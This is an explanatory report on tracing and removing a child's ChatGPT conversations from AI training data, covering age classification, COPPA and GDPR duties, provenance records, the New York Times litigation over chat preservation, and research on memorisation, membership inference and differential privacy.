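Raising the share of minors identified from 90% to 97% catches 70,000 more minors and flags about 880,000 more adults, or roughly 13 adults per additional minor. Going from 97% to 99% flags about 57 more adults per additional minor.

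The probability threshold for flagging an account depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that an account belongs to a minor, *M* the harm of missing a minor, and *A* the harm of wrongly flagging an adult. Flagging the account does less expected harm than not flagging it if *pM* > (1 − *p*)*A*, or equivalently *p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

If a flag only keeps chats out of training, an adult flagged by mistake loses nothing and may never notice, while the company loses some data it can probably spare. If *A*, the harm of wrongly flagging an adult, is 1 and *M*, the harm of missing a minor, is 20, the company should exclude every account that has more than a 1 in 21 chance, about 5%, of belonging to a minor. If a flag locks an adult out of an account he needs for work, *A* might also be 20, which would raise the threshold to 50%. These numbers are invented, and *M*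 may be higher for access too, because a child in an adult service can come across sexual or violent material. But a company could use a different threshold for each decision, leaving a doubtful account fully open and still not training on it.

OpenAI restricts accounts it predicts belong to minors but doesn't lock them, and an adult can lift the restrictions by verifying their age. OpenAI also stops showing ads in these accounts. Its help page doesn't mention automatically excluding their data from training.

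Excluding too many adults from training may make a model serve some of them less well. The adults a classifier mistakes for children probably have something in common with children, such as asking about homework or writing in simple English, and the model would never train on their chats. A company should also set flagged chats aside rather than delete them. In the example, deletion would destroy the chat histories of 450,000 adults.

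A mistaken flag creates more work once a model has trained on the chats, because each flagged account adds to the forget set, the training data that the company must remove. In the example, a third of those accounts would be included by mistake. The company might reasonably want stronger evidence before altering a finished model than before leaving a chat out of the next model's training data.

### Chats from before the age check

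An age check establishes how old a user is today, but whether she could consent depends on how old she was when she wrote each chat. Suppose the girl keeps her account and verifies her age with a passport when she turns 18. ChatGPT then treats her as an adult and stops predicting her age, but she was twelve when she wrote her chats about fractions. The company can work out exactly which chats she wrote while under age if it keeps her date of birth, but not if it keeps only the result "over 18".

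For old chats, a finding that a user is under age is more useful than a finding that she is an adult. If she is under age in October, she was also under age in March, so the company can exclude everything she wrote before the check. A finding that she is an adult clears only the chats from after she became old enough to consent.

This reasoning fails if several people share the account. A father might use it for work during the day and his daughter for homework in the evening. A classifier that scores the account as a whole may label it an adult's. If the father then verifies his age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account, including on his daughter's chats. The company could score each conversation separately, but it would make more mistakes because one conversation contains much less evidence than a year of use. Since the father loses little if his chats are excluded from training,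 the simpler solution is to exclude the whole account if any part of it looks like a child's.

Many models are also older than the classifier. ChatGPT had been public for more than three years when OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, so the system could not have screened the chats used to train earlier models. OpenAI could run it on the chats it still has, but some users have deleted theirs, and the de-identified copies lack the account details that the prediction partly relies on. Even with a correct list of children's accounts, OpenAI would need provenance records, which link data to the datasets and models that used it, to identify the models trained on those children's chats. It would also have to repeat the search whenever an improved classifier could find children that the old one missed. The company has some reason not to search at all, because the results could give it actual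 knowledge that it had collected children's data.

### Collecting more data to establish age

Age checks require a company to collect more personal data. To find the children among its users, it may have to ask millions of adults for selfies or passports. Some of the adults in TechRadar's report objected to this. OpenAI lets users object to age prediction by email, but the other way to stop it, according to the help page, is to verify their age with Persona, which requires a selfie or a document.

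Companies can keep less of the data they collect to check ages. Hanaoka and colleagues point out that software can estimate an age without storing the photo, and Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days, though users have to trust that this happens. After deletion, a company may be unable to show why it judged an account to be an adult's. Age estimates can also be less accurate if earlier photos aren't kept. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, found that one Idemia algorithm's average error fell from 3.0 to 2.0 years when it also had an earlier photo of the same person at a known age.

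Predicting age from behaviour requires no new documents, though it means analysing private chats for a purpose the user may not expect. It seems the better approach for removing training data, because a company can leave every doubtful account out of training without asking anyone to prove their age. The company needs selfies and passports mainly to restrict what people can do.

American services also risked breaking COPPA by checking a child's age, which the law firm Pillsbury calls "somewhat paradoxical". In a policy statement on 25 February, the FTC (2026) said it will not bring COPPA enforcement actions against certain services that collect, use or disclose personal information solely to determine a user's age. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the policy covers services for a general or mixed audience. To qualify, they must use a reasonably accurate method, tell users about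 it, keep the information secure, make sure outside vendors protect it, and use and keep it only for the age check.

The statement doesn't change the COPPA rule, though the FTC plans a formal review of it, according to Mayer Brown's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Age Verification Technologies Under COPPA* (2026). State attorneys general can also enforce COPPA, and the FTC's promise does not bind them. It is less clear whether the policy protects a company that runs a classifier over old chats, because the company did not collect those chats solely to determine anyone's age. Even under the policy, training on a child's chats still requires a parent's consent.

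## Tracing their data through datasets and models

Once the company accepts that the girl was twelve, it knows which account is hers and can find seven months of chats. To find out which datasets contain those chats and which models trained on them, it needs a provenance record. The record should also cover the terms on which the company collected each chat and everything the company made from it. Hutson and colleagues point out that the usual deletion tools assume data sits in tidy rows. The record has to keep track of the girl's chats even after they leave the rows they started in.

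### What the record must hold

| Entry | In the girl's case | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Account identifier | A random code that stands for her account | To connect later copies to one person |
| Age status, with date and evidence | 19, stated by the user in March; 12, reported by her mother in October | To decide which chats are affected |
| Consent terms | The version of the terms and her training setting at the time of each chat | To know what permission it relied on |
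| Dataset version | The rows that contain her chats | To know what to take out |
| Training run | Each run that used those rows, and in what order | To find the affected models |
| Checkpoint | Each saved copy and the step at which engineers saved it | To tell affected copies from clean ones |
| Derivatives | Labels, synthetic text, reward models and distilled models | To find what a search for her chats would miss |

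Engineers should add new entries without overwriting old ones. If the October entry replaced the March one, the record would no longer show that the company had thought she was an adult all summer, and under COPPA the company's belief about her age may decide whether it broke the law. Engineers also have to write the record while they build the datasets, since they can rarely reconstruct it afterwards. The record takes little storage, since a 16-byte code on each of ten million chats adds up to 160 megabytes.

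### Following one account

Suppose the girl had 210 conversations. An engineer looks up her account code in the list of datasets and finds 140 of them in dataset 7, which the company finished in June, and 60 in dataset 8, finished in September. The other ten never entered a dataset. No model has trained on dataset 8 yet, so the engineer can just remove those 60 conversations from it.

Dataset 7 is more complicated. Reviewers compared answers in four of its conversations, and the company trained a reward model on the reviewers' choices. A fifth conversation, about the divorce, served as the template for 50 synthetic conversations. The forget set therefore contains her 140 rows, the four comparisons and the 50 synthetic conversations.

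The engineer then looks for training runs that used her conversations, the invented chats or the reward model. Run A trained the current chatbot on dataset 7, including the invented chats. Run B trained a different chatbot on none of her conversations, but it used the reward model, so it counts too. Engineers saved a checkpoint of run A every 1,000 steps, and the record of the data's order shows that the run reached the first of her rows at step 3,400. If it had not yet used the invented chats or the reward model by then, the checkpoints from steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 are unaffected by her data. Finally, the company distilled a small model for phones from run A's chatbot, so the phone model is affected as well.

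These numbers are hypothetical, but the general method is to start from the account and follow every link forward until none are left. It fails wherever a link is missing. Without the code that ties the 50 invented chats to their pattern, for example, those chats would stay unnoticed in the next model's training data.

### Where the trail breaks

The company may lose the ability to trace the girl's chats before training begins, if it strips the account code from them along with her other identifying details. Her chats are then still in dataset 7, but no row is linked to her.

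Article 11 of the GDPR partly excuses the company in this situation. A company that no longer needs to know whose data it holds does not have to keep extra information just to answer requests. If it can show that it cannot identify the person, the right to erasure does not apply unless that person supplies information that makes identification possible. The girl's mother could supply the chats as text to search for, but only if she saved a copy before the company deleted them.

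A safer arrangement is to label each row with a random code and have a separate team keep the table that links codes to accounts somewhere else. Researchers who use the dataset then never see users' identities, but the company can still remove a user's data. The GDPR calls this pseudonymisation and still treats the data as personal. A company that keeps its data traceable may therefore have more legal duties than one that makes it untraceable, which may discourage companies from keeping the links they need for removal.

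A copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and other news publishers gives some idea of how much text survives de-identification. The court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) said its process removed names, contact details and numeric identifiers but was not designed to remove private facts that don't identify anyone. A text search might therefore still find the girl's messages. But before delivering the conversations in December 2025, OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per conversation. According to a later motion by the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026), the judge called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. Redaction on that scale would hide a child's secrets better but leave little text to match with her original chats.

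Removing duplicates can leave a passage recorded under only one of the people who submitted it. Suppose the girl and 300 other pupils paste in the same worksheet, and the clean-up program keeps one copy. If it keeps another pupil's copy, the record shows nothing under the girl's code, although the model trained on the same words. If it keeps hers, deleting it also removes text that an eligible user had allowed the company to use. The company can avoid both problems by listing all 301 codes on the row that is kept.

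When a model translates a chat or generates variations of it, the new versions may share no sentences with the original. The only dependable way to link them is for engineers to copy the original chat's ID to each version as they make it. Even that doesn't help if they give a model a thousand chats and ask for a list of typical homework questions, because each question could have come from any of those chats.

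If the company stores ratings only as totals, such as 61% of 40,000 users liking shorter answers, it has no separate record of the girl's thumbs-up to delete. Removing her vote would change the figure by at most 0.0025 percentage points, so this gap probably does her no harm. Contractors' copies are a more serious problem. An outside firm that reviews chats may keep them in spreadsheets and backups that the AI company cannot search, so the record needs an entry for every transfer, with the date and the contractor's confirmation that it has deleted its copies. The reliability of that confirmation depends on the contractor's own records.

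Distillation leaves no particular rows to look for. The phone model might train on five million of the chatbot's answers, all produced by weights that the girl's chats had slightly changed, and nobody can sort out which answers carry her influence. The record can only show which chatbot the phone model learned from, so the company has to treat the whole phone model as a derivative or leave it alone. Leaving it alone seems reasonable for one girl, since the effect is likely to be too small to measure, but it might not be reasonable for 300,000 children. And if a customer distilled its own model from the chatbot's answers, the company may not know that the model exists.

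### Keeping enough to find the copies

The company needs the girl's chats to search for copies, so it should trace the copies before deleting the chats. But a forgotten backup can turn up a year later, when the company will need a way to recognise her chats without having kept them.

The company can trace a user's chats by keeping a hash of each one. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, such as one of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same string, and it is impractical to work out a long, unpredictable text from its hash. To find the chats in an old backup, the company can hash every row and compare the results with its list of hashes. Short messages are less safe, because someone who guesses "I'm twelve" can hash the guess and see whether it matches. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

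An ordinary hash changes completely if a single comma changes, so it won't match a copy from which the company has removed the names. The company can hash the cleaned version too, or hash short overlapping runs of words. A passage of 100 words contains 96 runs of five words. Replacing one name changes at most five of them, so at least 91 still match. Replacing ten widely spaced names changes 50, leaving 46 matches, which may still be enough to flag the passage for a closer look.

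If the dataset still exists, a list of row numbers is simpler and reveals less. With either method, the company keeps something about a child after promising to delete her data. A hash filed under her account code is probably still personal data in Europe. Article 17 of the GDPR lets a company keep data it needs to comply with a legal obligation. This might cover such a list, but the company would have to keep it for that purpose only. A sensible time to delete the list is when the company retires the last affected model.

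### When a court forbids deletion

A court can also require a company to keep chats that its users have deleted. The publishers in the New York Times case wanted to know how often ChatGPT had repeated their articles and feared the evidence was being deleted. In January 2025 OpenAI told the court that it had no way to preserve only the conversations that referred to the publishers' content. On 13 May the court told OpenAI to stop erasing ChatGPT's output logs and to store separately any that it would normally have deleted.

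The order covered chats in the free version of ChatGPT and the main paid plans, but not the versions for large businesses and universities, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). If the girl's mother had written that summer, OpenAI would have had to keep a copy of any chats it deleted, in a separate system open only to a small legal and security team. That copy would have been very useful for finding out what the training data contained. But OpenAI promised to use the stored data only to meet legal obligations, and it is debatable whether a search on behalf of a child would qualify. The order also covered only the conversations, so it did not preserve the links between them and the models.

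OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. It still holds some data from April to September 2025, though it no longer has to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. On 5 January 2026 the district court upheld the order to produce the 20 million conversations, the National Law Review reports. In March the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million, after removing identifying details, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

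The parties also disagree about what OpenAI can search. OpenAI said that it compresses chats for long-term storage and can then search only limited information about them, such as the date. It said that to find every chat containing a certain phrase, it would have to decompress billions of conversations. In September 2024 it had also told the court that it had no tools to search its training datasets efficiently. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that OpenAI's own witness eventually admitted that it could search both the chats and the training datasets, and had already done so. They also say that continued deletions forced OpenAI to replace about 5% of the conversations they had chosen for the sample. OpenAI answered in mid-August that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were complaining about routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI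 Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

Whoever is right, the publishers needed lawyers, experts and two years of litigation to test OpenAI's statements about its own systems. If the company tells a mother that it cannot find her daughter's chats in its training data, she can do much less to check.

### Searching without records

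A company that still has its training data can search the text directly. The fastest method uses a suffix array, an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase then sit next to each other, as words with the same first letters do in a dictionary. A search that halves the list at each step needs about 42 steps to find a phrase among 4.6 trillion tokens.

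*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes an answer from OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and finds the passages in it that appear word for word in the model's training data. The tool keeps the longest and rarest passages, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks the documents by relevance. In a test on 98 conversations, a search took 4.46 seconds on average on a machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory and 40 terabytes of fast storage. Any large developer can afford such a machine.

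The tool's accuracy is harder to judge. GPT-4o rated the documents for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, giving the first document in the list an average of 1.82 and the first five an average of 1.50. These scores measure whether a document is about the same subject as the answer, not how often the tool finds the text that the model learned from. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer.

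To find the girl's data, the company can skip the model's answers and search the index for unusual phrases from her chats. If it uses chats only in post-training, it could start with that data, which may be fairly small. OLMo 2's post-training data, for example, is 1.6 billion tokens, about one part in 2,900 of the total.

Exact search has trouble with edited text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, an edit similar to replacing the names in a chat. The measure was mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the true source ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on seven-token passages, but scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower on passages of more than 15 tokens, because each new name splits the passage into short pieces that match many documents.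 A search of de-identified chats should therefore combine the results for several short phrases that contain no names.

Missing some of the chats may matter more than it seems. Marino and colleagues cite research which found that removing only some of the faulty data from a training set could backfire. That research was not about children's chats, but a company that finds 90 of the girl's 140 conversations should not assume that removing them does 64% of the job.

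### Estimating which examples mattered

Text search shows where a passage is, but not whether it changed the model. Training data attribution is a family of statistical methods that estimate how a model's behaviour would differ without a given training example. The best-known method uses influence functions. Let *g* be the gradient of the error on the training example (the ∇*L* of an ordinary training step), and let *q* be the same for an answer the company wants to explain. If the model trained on *n* examples, removing this one changes the error on the answer by roughly

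(1/*n*) *q*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*

where *H* is a table that describes how the gradients change as the weights change. If the result is large and positive, the model would have been worse at producing that answer without the example.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a large model. With 70 billion weights, *H* would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries. At two bytes per number, one gradient would fill 140 gigabytes, and the gradients for 3.8 million training examples would need more than 500,000 terabytes. Researchers therefore compress each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers. *LoRIF* (2026) used such compression to estimate influence in a 70-billion-weight model across 3.8 million post-training examples, and could reuse the stored results for new questions. But shorter lists give worse estimates, so the company has to balance accuracy against cost.

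Researchers can check the estimates by retraining a model without certain examples and seeing what changes. *dattri-LLM* (2026) did this on models of up to 7 billion weights, with 50 training sequences at a time. Keeping 8,192 numbers per gradient instead of 512 brought the estimates closer to the real changes in all three models tested, but made them much slower to compute. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that redundant text and irrelevant distractors both make attribution less accurate. Attribution is therefore likely to be less accurate for the girl's questions about fractions, which thousands of other children have probably asked in nearly the same words.

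Attribution is also worse than keyword search at finding a particular passage. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) traced the answers of an 8-billion-weight model through more than 160 billion tokens. Its method was the best at finding examples that influenced an answer, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact in question. A company that wants to locate the girl's chats should therefore search the text, then use attribution to estimate which chats affected the model most and perhaps deal with those first. Both methods need the training data, so neither helps a company that has deleted it.

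### What developers must disclose

Since January 2026, California's training-data transparency law, Assembly Bill 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the datasets used to develop their systems. They must list the sources or owners of the data, when they collected it and when they first used it. They must also disclose whether it includes personal information and whether they used synthetic data. They must give the number of data points too, but can give it as a range.

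The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission published a template for it in July 2025. A developer must state whether it trained on users' conversations with the model or on data from its other services, and describe those services in general terms. It must also disclose whether it trained on synthetic text, including text it generated for distillation. It must give more detail about web data by listing the sites it copied from most.

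Neither law would let anyone trace one user's data. The girl's mother could learn that a model was trained on ChatGPT conversations, but not whether her daughter's were among them. At best, the dates could rule out direct training on her daughter's chats. If the company stopped collecting data for a model in February and the girl signed up in March, her chats were not in that data, though the model might still be derived from one trained on them.

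Her right to see her own data is more useful. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can ask a company whether it is using her data, obtain a copy, and find out who received it. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company must normally name the actual recipients if the person asks. That could reveal which contractors had copies of the girl's chats. But if the company has stripped the identifiers from its training data, Article 11 may excuse it here as well, and its answer may cover only the chats still in her account.

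## How much a trained model keeps from one user

By this point the company has traced 140 of the girl's conversations to its current chatbot. The chatbot may be able to reproduce something she wrote, such as a sentence about her epilepsy tablets. It may also predict her sentences slightly better than it would have without her chats, even if it never writes them out. And her chats may have slightly improved its answers to other children.

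Reproduced text harms the girl most, because a stranger could learn about her illness from it. A trace usually reveals only that the company trained on her chats. That can still harm her if being in the dataset is itself revealing. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model trained only on data from people with a rare disease. The general improvement the company wanted from the chats does her almost no harm.

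*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating memorisation from general ability by comparing the model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. If the reference model gives a text the probability *r* and the company's model gives it a higher probability *p*, the company's model has memorised log₂(*p*/*r*) bits of it. For example, if the reference model gives one of the girl's sentences a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰ and the chatbot gives it 1 in 2³⁰, the chatbot has memorised 10 bits about that sentence, and another 30 bits would be needed to specify it exactly.

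### Text the model can reproduce

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write out passages from its training data. By 2023 researchers had done the same with commercial models and had also found that larger models reproduce more of their training data. Researchers now agree that models memorise some text, but they still disagree about what counts as evidence of it.

A good model could write "my parents are getting divorced and I don't know what to do" without having memorised anyone's chat. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training text with similar text that the model has never seen. Given the openings of Wikipedia passages, the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for about 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of the unseen ones.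 So about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just good prediction.

A model can also memorise a passage that nobody will ever see it produce. Cooper and colleagues found that when Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave a 50-token passage from a book a probability of only 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book, that was enough to indicate memorisation, because comparable unseen text scored even lower. No realistic number of attempts would produce a passage that improbable, so they would call a passage extractable only if the model has memorised it and will almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

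A company could truthfully report that its model leaks almost nothing on average even if the model gives out one child's email address. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) tested an open model, Pythia-6.9B, on 500 training documents that contained a real identifier, such as an email address. Given the opening of each document, the model reproduced the exact identifier from 83 of them (16.6%), but it did not do so when given the opening of a different document. Yet in a broader sample of the same training data, tests based on the model's answers were on average no better at recognising training documents than a simple program that never used the model.

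### What makes a model memorise a passage

The best controlled evidence comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which trained pairs of nearly identical models, with 1 or 8 billion weights, on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. In each pair, the researchers added texts to one model's training data, inserting each text between 1 and 256 times. They chose the number of copies at random to separate the effect of repetition from that of the text itself.

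More copies led to more memorisation, and the larger models needed fewer copies. With 16 copies of a made-up biography among 100 billion tokens, the 8-billion-weight model could supply a missing personal detail almost every time when the tester gave it the rest of the biography, but did much worse with only the name. A classmate who already knows a lot about the girl might therefore get more out of a chatbot than a stranger. The same number of copies had less effect among 500 billion tokens, because they made up a smaller share of the training data.

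Memorisation also depended on when the texts appeared in training. If they appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them, but if they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorised more than if they had been spread throughout. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers put sensitive data early in training, though a checkpoint from that period could still contain it.

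Unusual text also tends to leave a stronger trace. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) found this for long passages and for passages with many rare words in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The model probably keeps little from the girl's common questions about fractions, but a long message about a named school, a quarrel and an epilepsy drug is much more distinctive.

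Rewording doesn't reliably prevent memorisation. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased biographies, and those models could still supply the personal details. The company based 50 synthetic conversations on the girl's chat about the divorce. If those conversations still contain facts from the chat, a model trained on them could learn some of those facts.

### Testing for a single chat

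Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. It gives the text a score, for example based on how well the model predicts it, and flags the text if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the test is run on 1,000 chats from the training data and 1,000 unseen ones. If it flags 300 of the training chats, its true positive rate is 30%. If it flags 50 of the unseen chats, its false positive rate is 5%. As with the age classifier, a lower threshold raises both rates.

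Researchers often sum up a test by its AUC, the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table shows how well a simple test worked on the texts that Wei and colleagues inserted into the training data of their model, which has 8 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in the training data | AUC for book passages | AUC for biographies |
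|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A text that appears only once in the training data is almost undetectable, and most of the girl's chats probably appear only once. Some earlier tests seemed to detect training texts much better, but the unseen texts they used for comparison were often newer, so a test could score well just by telling older texts from newer ones. On one such benchmark, Maricato reached an AUC of 0.97 with a program that only checked which words a text contained.

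Stronger tests need a lot of computing power because the tester trains many comparison models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group the real model resembles. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 such models, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights. When each model trained once on the usual amount of data for its size, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. Changing the order of the training data could also change the answer for a particular text. Few outsiders could afford to repeat this for a commercial chatbot.

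A model can carry a trace of a girl's chat without being at all likely to repeat it. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' test flagged most strongly in one model, 713 were in the training data, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them with meaningful probability. Even for the easiest one, someone would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing it.

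### Why chats in post-training may be different

Most of this evidence comes from pre-training on web text, where one user's writing is a tiny part of the data. Morris and colleagues estimated how much a model can memorise by training small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Other estimates are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight for its own models. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured up to 2 bits per weight in the small add-ons that developers often use for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

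If the highest of these figures holds for a model with 8 billion weights, the model can store about 29 billion bits. Spread evenly over 15 trillion tokens of pre-training data, that is 0.002 bits per token. At 500 tokens per conversation, the girl's 140 conversations would get about 134 bits, enough for 17 letters. Models don't spread their capacity evenly, which is why they reproduce some documents word for word.

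The limit is much less reassuring for post-training. The same capacity spread over OLMo 2's 1.6 billion tokens of post-training data would be 18 bits per token, enough to store the text uncompressed. Pre-training has already used much of that capacity, so the model won't store everything, but it has enough room for a few thousand intimate chats.

Post-training also comes last, and developers may train on the data several times. In one experiment by Hayes and colleagues, a model trained twice on half of a dataset had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.62 for a model trained once on the whole dataset. An intimate chat also contains facts that appear nowhere on the web. However, *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on small, specialised datasets may reduce memorisation, though it doesn't remove the risk.

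How much a model keeps from one user depends largely on how the company uses the chats. Developers often train a model to predict only the chatbot's answers, not the user's messages. This offers some protection, but the answers often repeat what the user said, as in "I'm sorry to hear about your parents' divorce". *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information* also found that models can memorise personal information that appeared only in the inputs. According to *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), a chatbot that learns from a reward model's scores through reinforcement learning trains on the girl's questions but not on the answers that originally came with them. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the answers that reviewers compared, so the text of those answers affects its weights more directly.

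There is some evidence that models memorise post-training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that open models readily reproduced this data, including data from reinforcement learning. Searching only for nearly identical strings would have missed at least nine-tenths of the recovered data. In *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 raw customer dialogues frequently reproduced customers' preferences, such as price range and food. Neither experiment used children's private chats, and the companies that have such chats do not appear to have published similar tests.

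The closest evidence may be an experiment with invented personas by Wei and colleagues. They inserted dialogues under random usernames into the training data, then gave the model a description of one persona and ten possible usernames. With 64 copies of a chat, the 8-billion-weight model chose the right username 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they gave it the username and asked for the persona, it did little better than chance. So the model had learned something about the link between a persona and its chats, but only some questions revealed it. These chats were part of pre-training, and a child's private chat would normally have far fewer than 64 copies.

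### Testing many chats from one person

A test can combine weak evidence from many chats. Suppose training on the girl's data raises each of her chats' scores by only a fifth of the normal variation between chats. With a false positive rate of 5%, a test on one chat would detect her participation about 7% of the time. If the company averages the scores of 100 chats whose errors are independent, the random variation shrinks to a tenth while the rise stays the same, so the test would detect her participation about 64% of the time.

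One person's chats resemble each other, so the errors from testing each chat don't fully cancel out when the results are combined. Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on texts from known sources and tested how well they could tell whether it had trained on a given source. For news sites, the AUC was 0.62 with one document per source and 0.68 with 50. If the errors had been independent, the AUC with 50 documents would have been about 0.98.

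In a test they call user inference, Kandpal and colleagues used other writing by the same person to detect whether a model had trained on that person's data. The test works without the original training text because a model trained on someone's emails also predicts that person's other emails slightly better. With several documents per person, the AUC was 0.88 for Enron employees' emails, 0.66 for news sites and 0.56 for Reddit comments. Emails contain names and signatures, and there were only 136 Enron users, so each contributed a large share of the data. Adding the same ten-token phrase to all of a Reddit user's comments raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.65. A girl who begins every chat with the same greeting would also be easier to detect.

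Limiting each user's contribution helped. For artificial news sources with a repeated phrase, the AUC fell from 0.77 with 100 documents per source to almost chance with five. A company with hundreds of millions of users could probably accept such a limit. It would leave most of the girl's 140 conversations out of the training data and reduce the damage if her age turned out to be wrong.

Newer methods have improved these results only modestly. *Source-balanced Capped Fisher* (Liu, Zou and Zhu, 2026) compares a person's texts with those of people who certainly did not contribute, and limits how much one extreme document can affect the result. With up to 16 new documents per source, its AUC ranged from 0.63 for comments by developers of the Chromium browser to 0.83 for Enron emails. At a target false positive rate of 5%, it detected only 9% to 14% of the sources that had contributed, and at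 10%, 17% to 33%.

A positive result from such a test is some evidence that the company trained on the girl's chats, but a negative result is very little evidence that it didn't, which limits the test's use as an audit. The tester also needs the probability the model gives each token, which a parent using an ordinary chatbot cannot see. All these experiments used small models fine-tuned directly on the texts, so they don't show how well the method would work on a large commercial chatbot.

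### Limiting one user's influence before training

Instead of measuring a user's influence afterwards, a company can limit it mathematically in advance. Let *D* be a dataset that contains all of the girl's chats, and *D*′ the same dataset with none of them. A training method *M* has user-level differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

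and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ exchanged. Pr stands for probability, which comes from the randomness in training. The number *ε* (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more protection, and *δ* (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions.

If we ignore *δ*, the girl's chats can multiply the probability of any result by at most exp(*ε*), which is about 2.7 when *ε* is 1 and about 2,980 when *ε* is 8. Suppose that without her chats, the chance of getting a model that reveals a certain fact about her is 1 in 10,000. With them, the chance is at most 2.7 in 10,000 when *ε* is 1, but it could be nearly 30% when *ε* is 8. These are upper limits, and the actual effect is usually much smaller. A strong guarantee would also help the company argue that the weights contain no personal data about her.

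To limit how much a model retains from any one user, the training program calculates how each user's data would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds enough random noise to hide any one user's contribution. Many developers do this for each training example instead, which is easier but protects only individual examples, not all of a user's data. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) compares two ways to protect all of a user's data. The developer can limit each user's total contribution directly, or start from a guarantee for single examples and calculate how much protection remains for a user with many examples.

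A trained model often keeps very little from one user, but a limit on the influence of each example protects a user less if they contributed many. If one example can multiply a probability by at most exp(*ε*), then *k* examples can multiply it by up to exp(*kε*), because the limit applies again each time an example is removed. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that its guarantee protects one prompt, not one person. In an experiment by Kandpal and colleagues, protecting individual Enron emails at *ε* = 2 lowered the AUC for detecting their authors from 0.88 to 0.65. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the share of authors detected rose from 4.4% to 8.8%.

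The guarantee for a group of users weakens in the same way. With user-level protection at *ε* = 1, ten children together could multiply a probability by about 22,000, and a hundred could multiply it by about 10⁴³. The allowance *δ* grows as well. Since no probability can exceed 1, the limit soon becomes meaningless. The guarantee no longer rules out that much influence, though a hundred children may not actually have it. A private model must still learn what large groups have in common to learn anything. A guarantee for one girl therefore puts no useful limit on the combined effect of 300,000 children's chats.

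Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion weights, was the largest open model trained from the start with differential privacy when it was released. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an *ε* of at most 2 and a *δ* of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not for each user. One sequence can therefore multiply a probability by at most about 7.4. If the girl's conversations filled 140 sequences, the limit for all of them together would be exp(280), a number with 122 digits. Google trained the model on web pages, code and scientific articles, where one person's writing can also fill many sequences.

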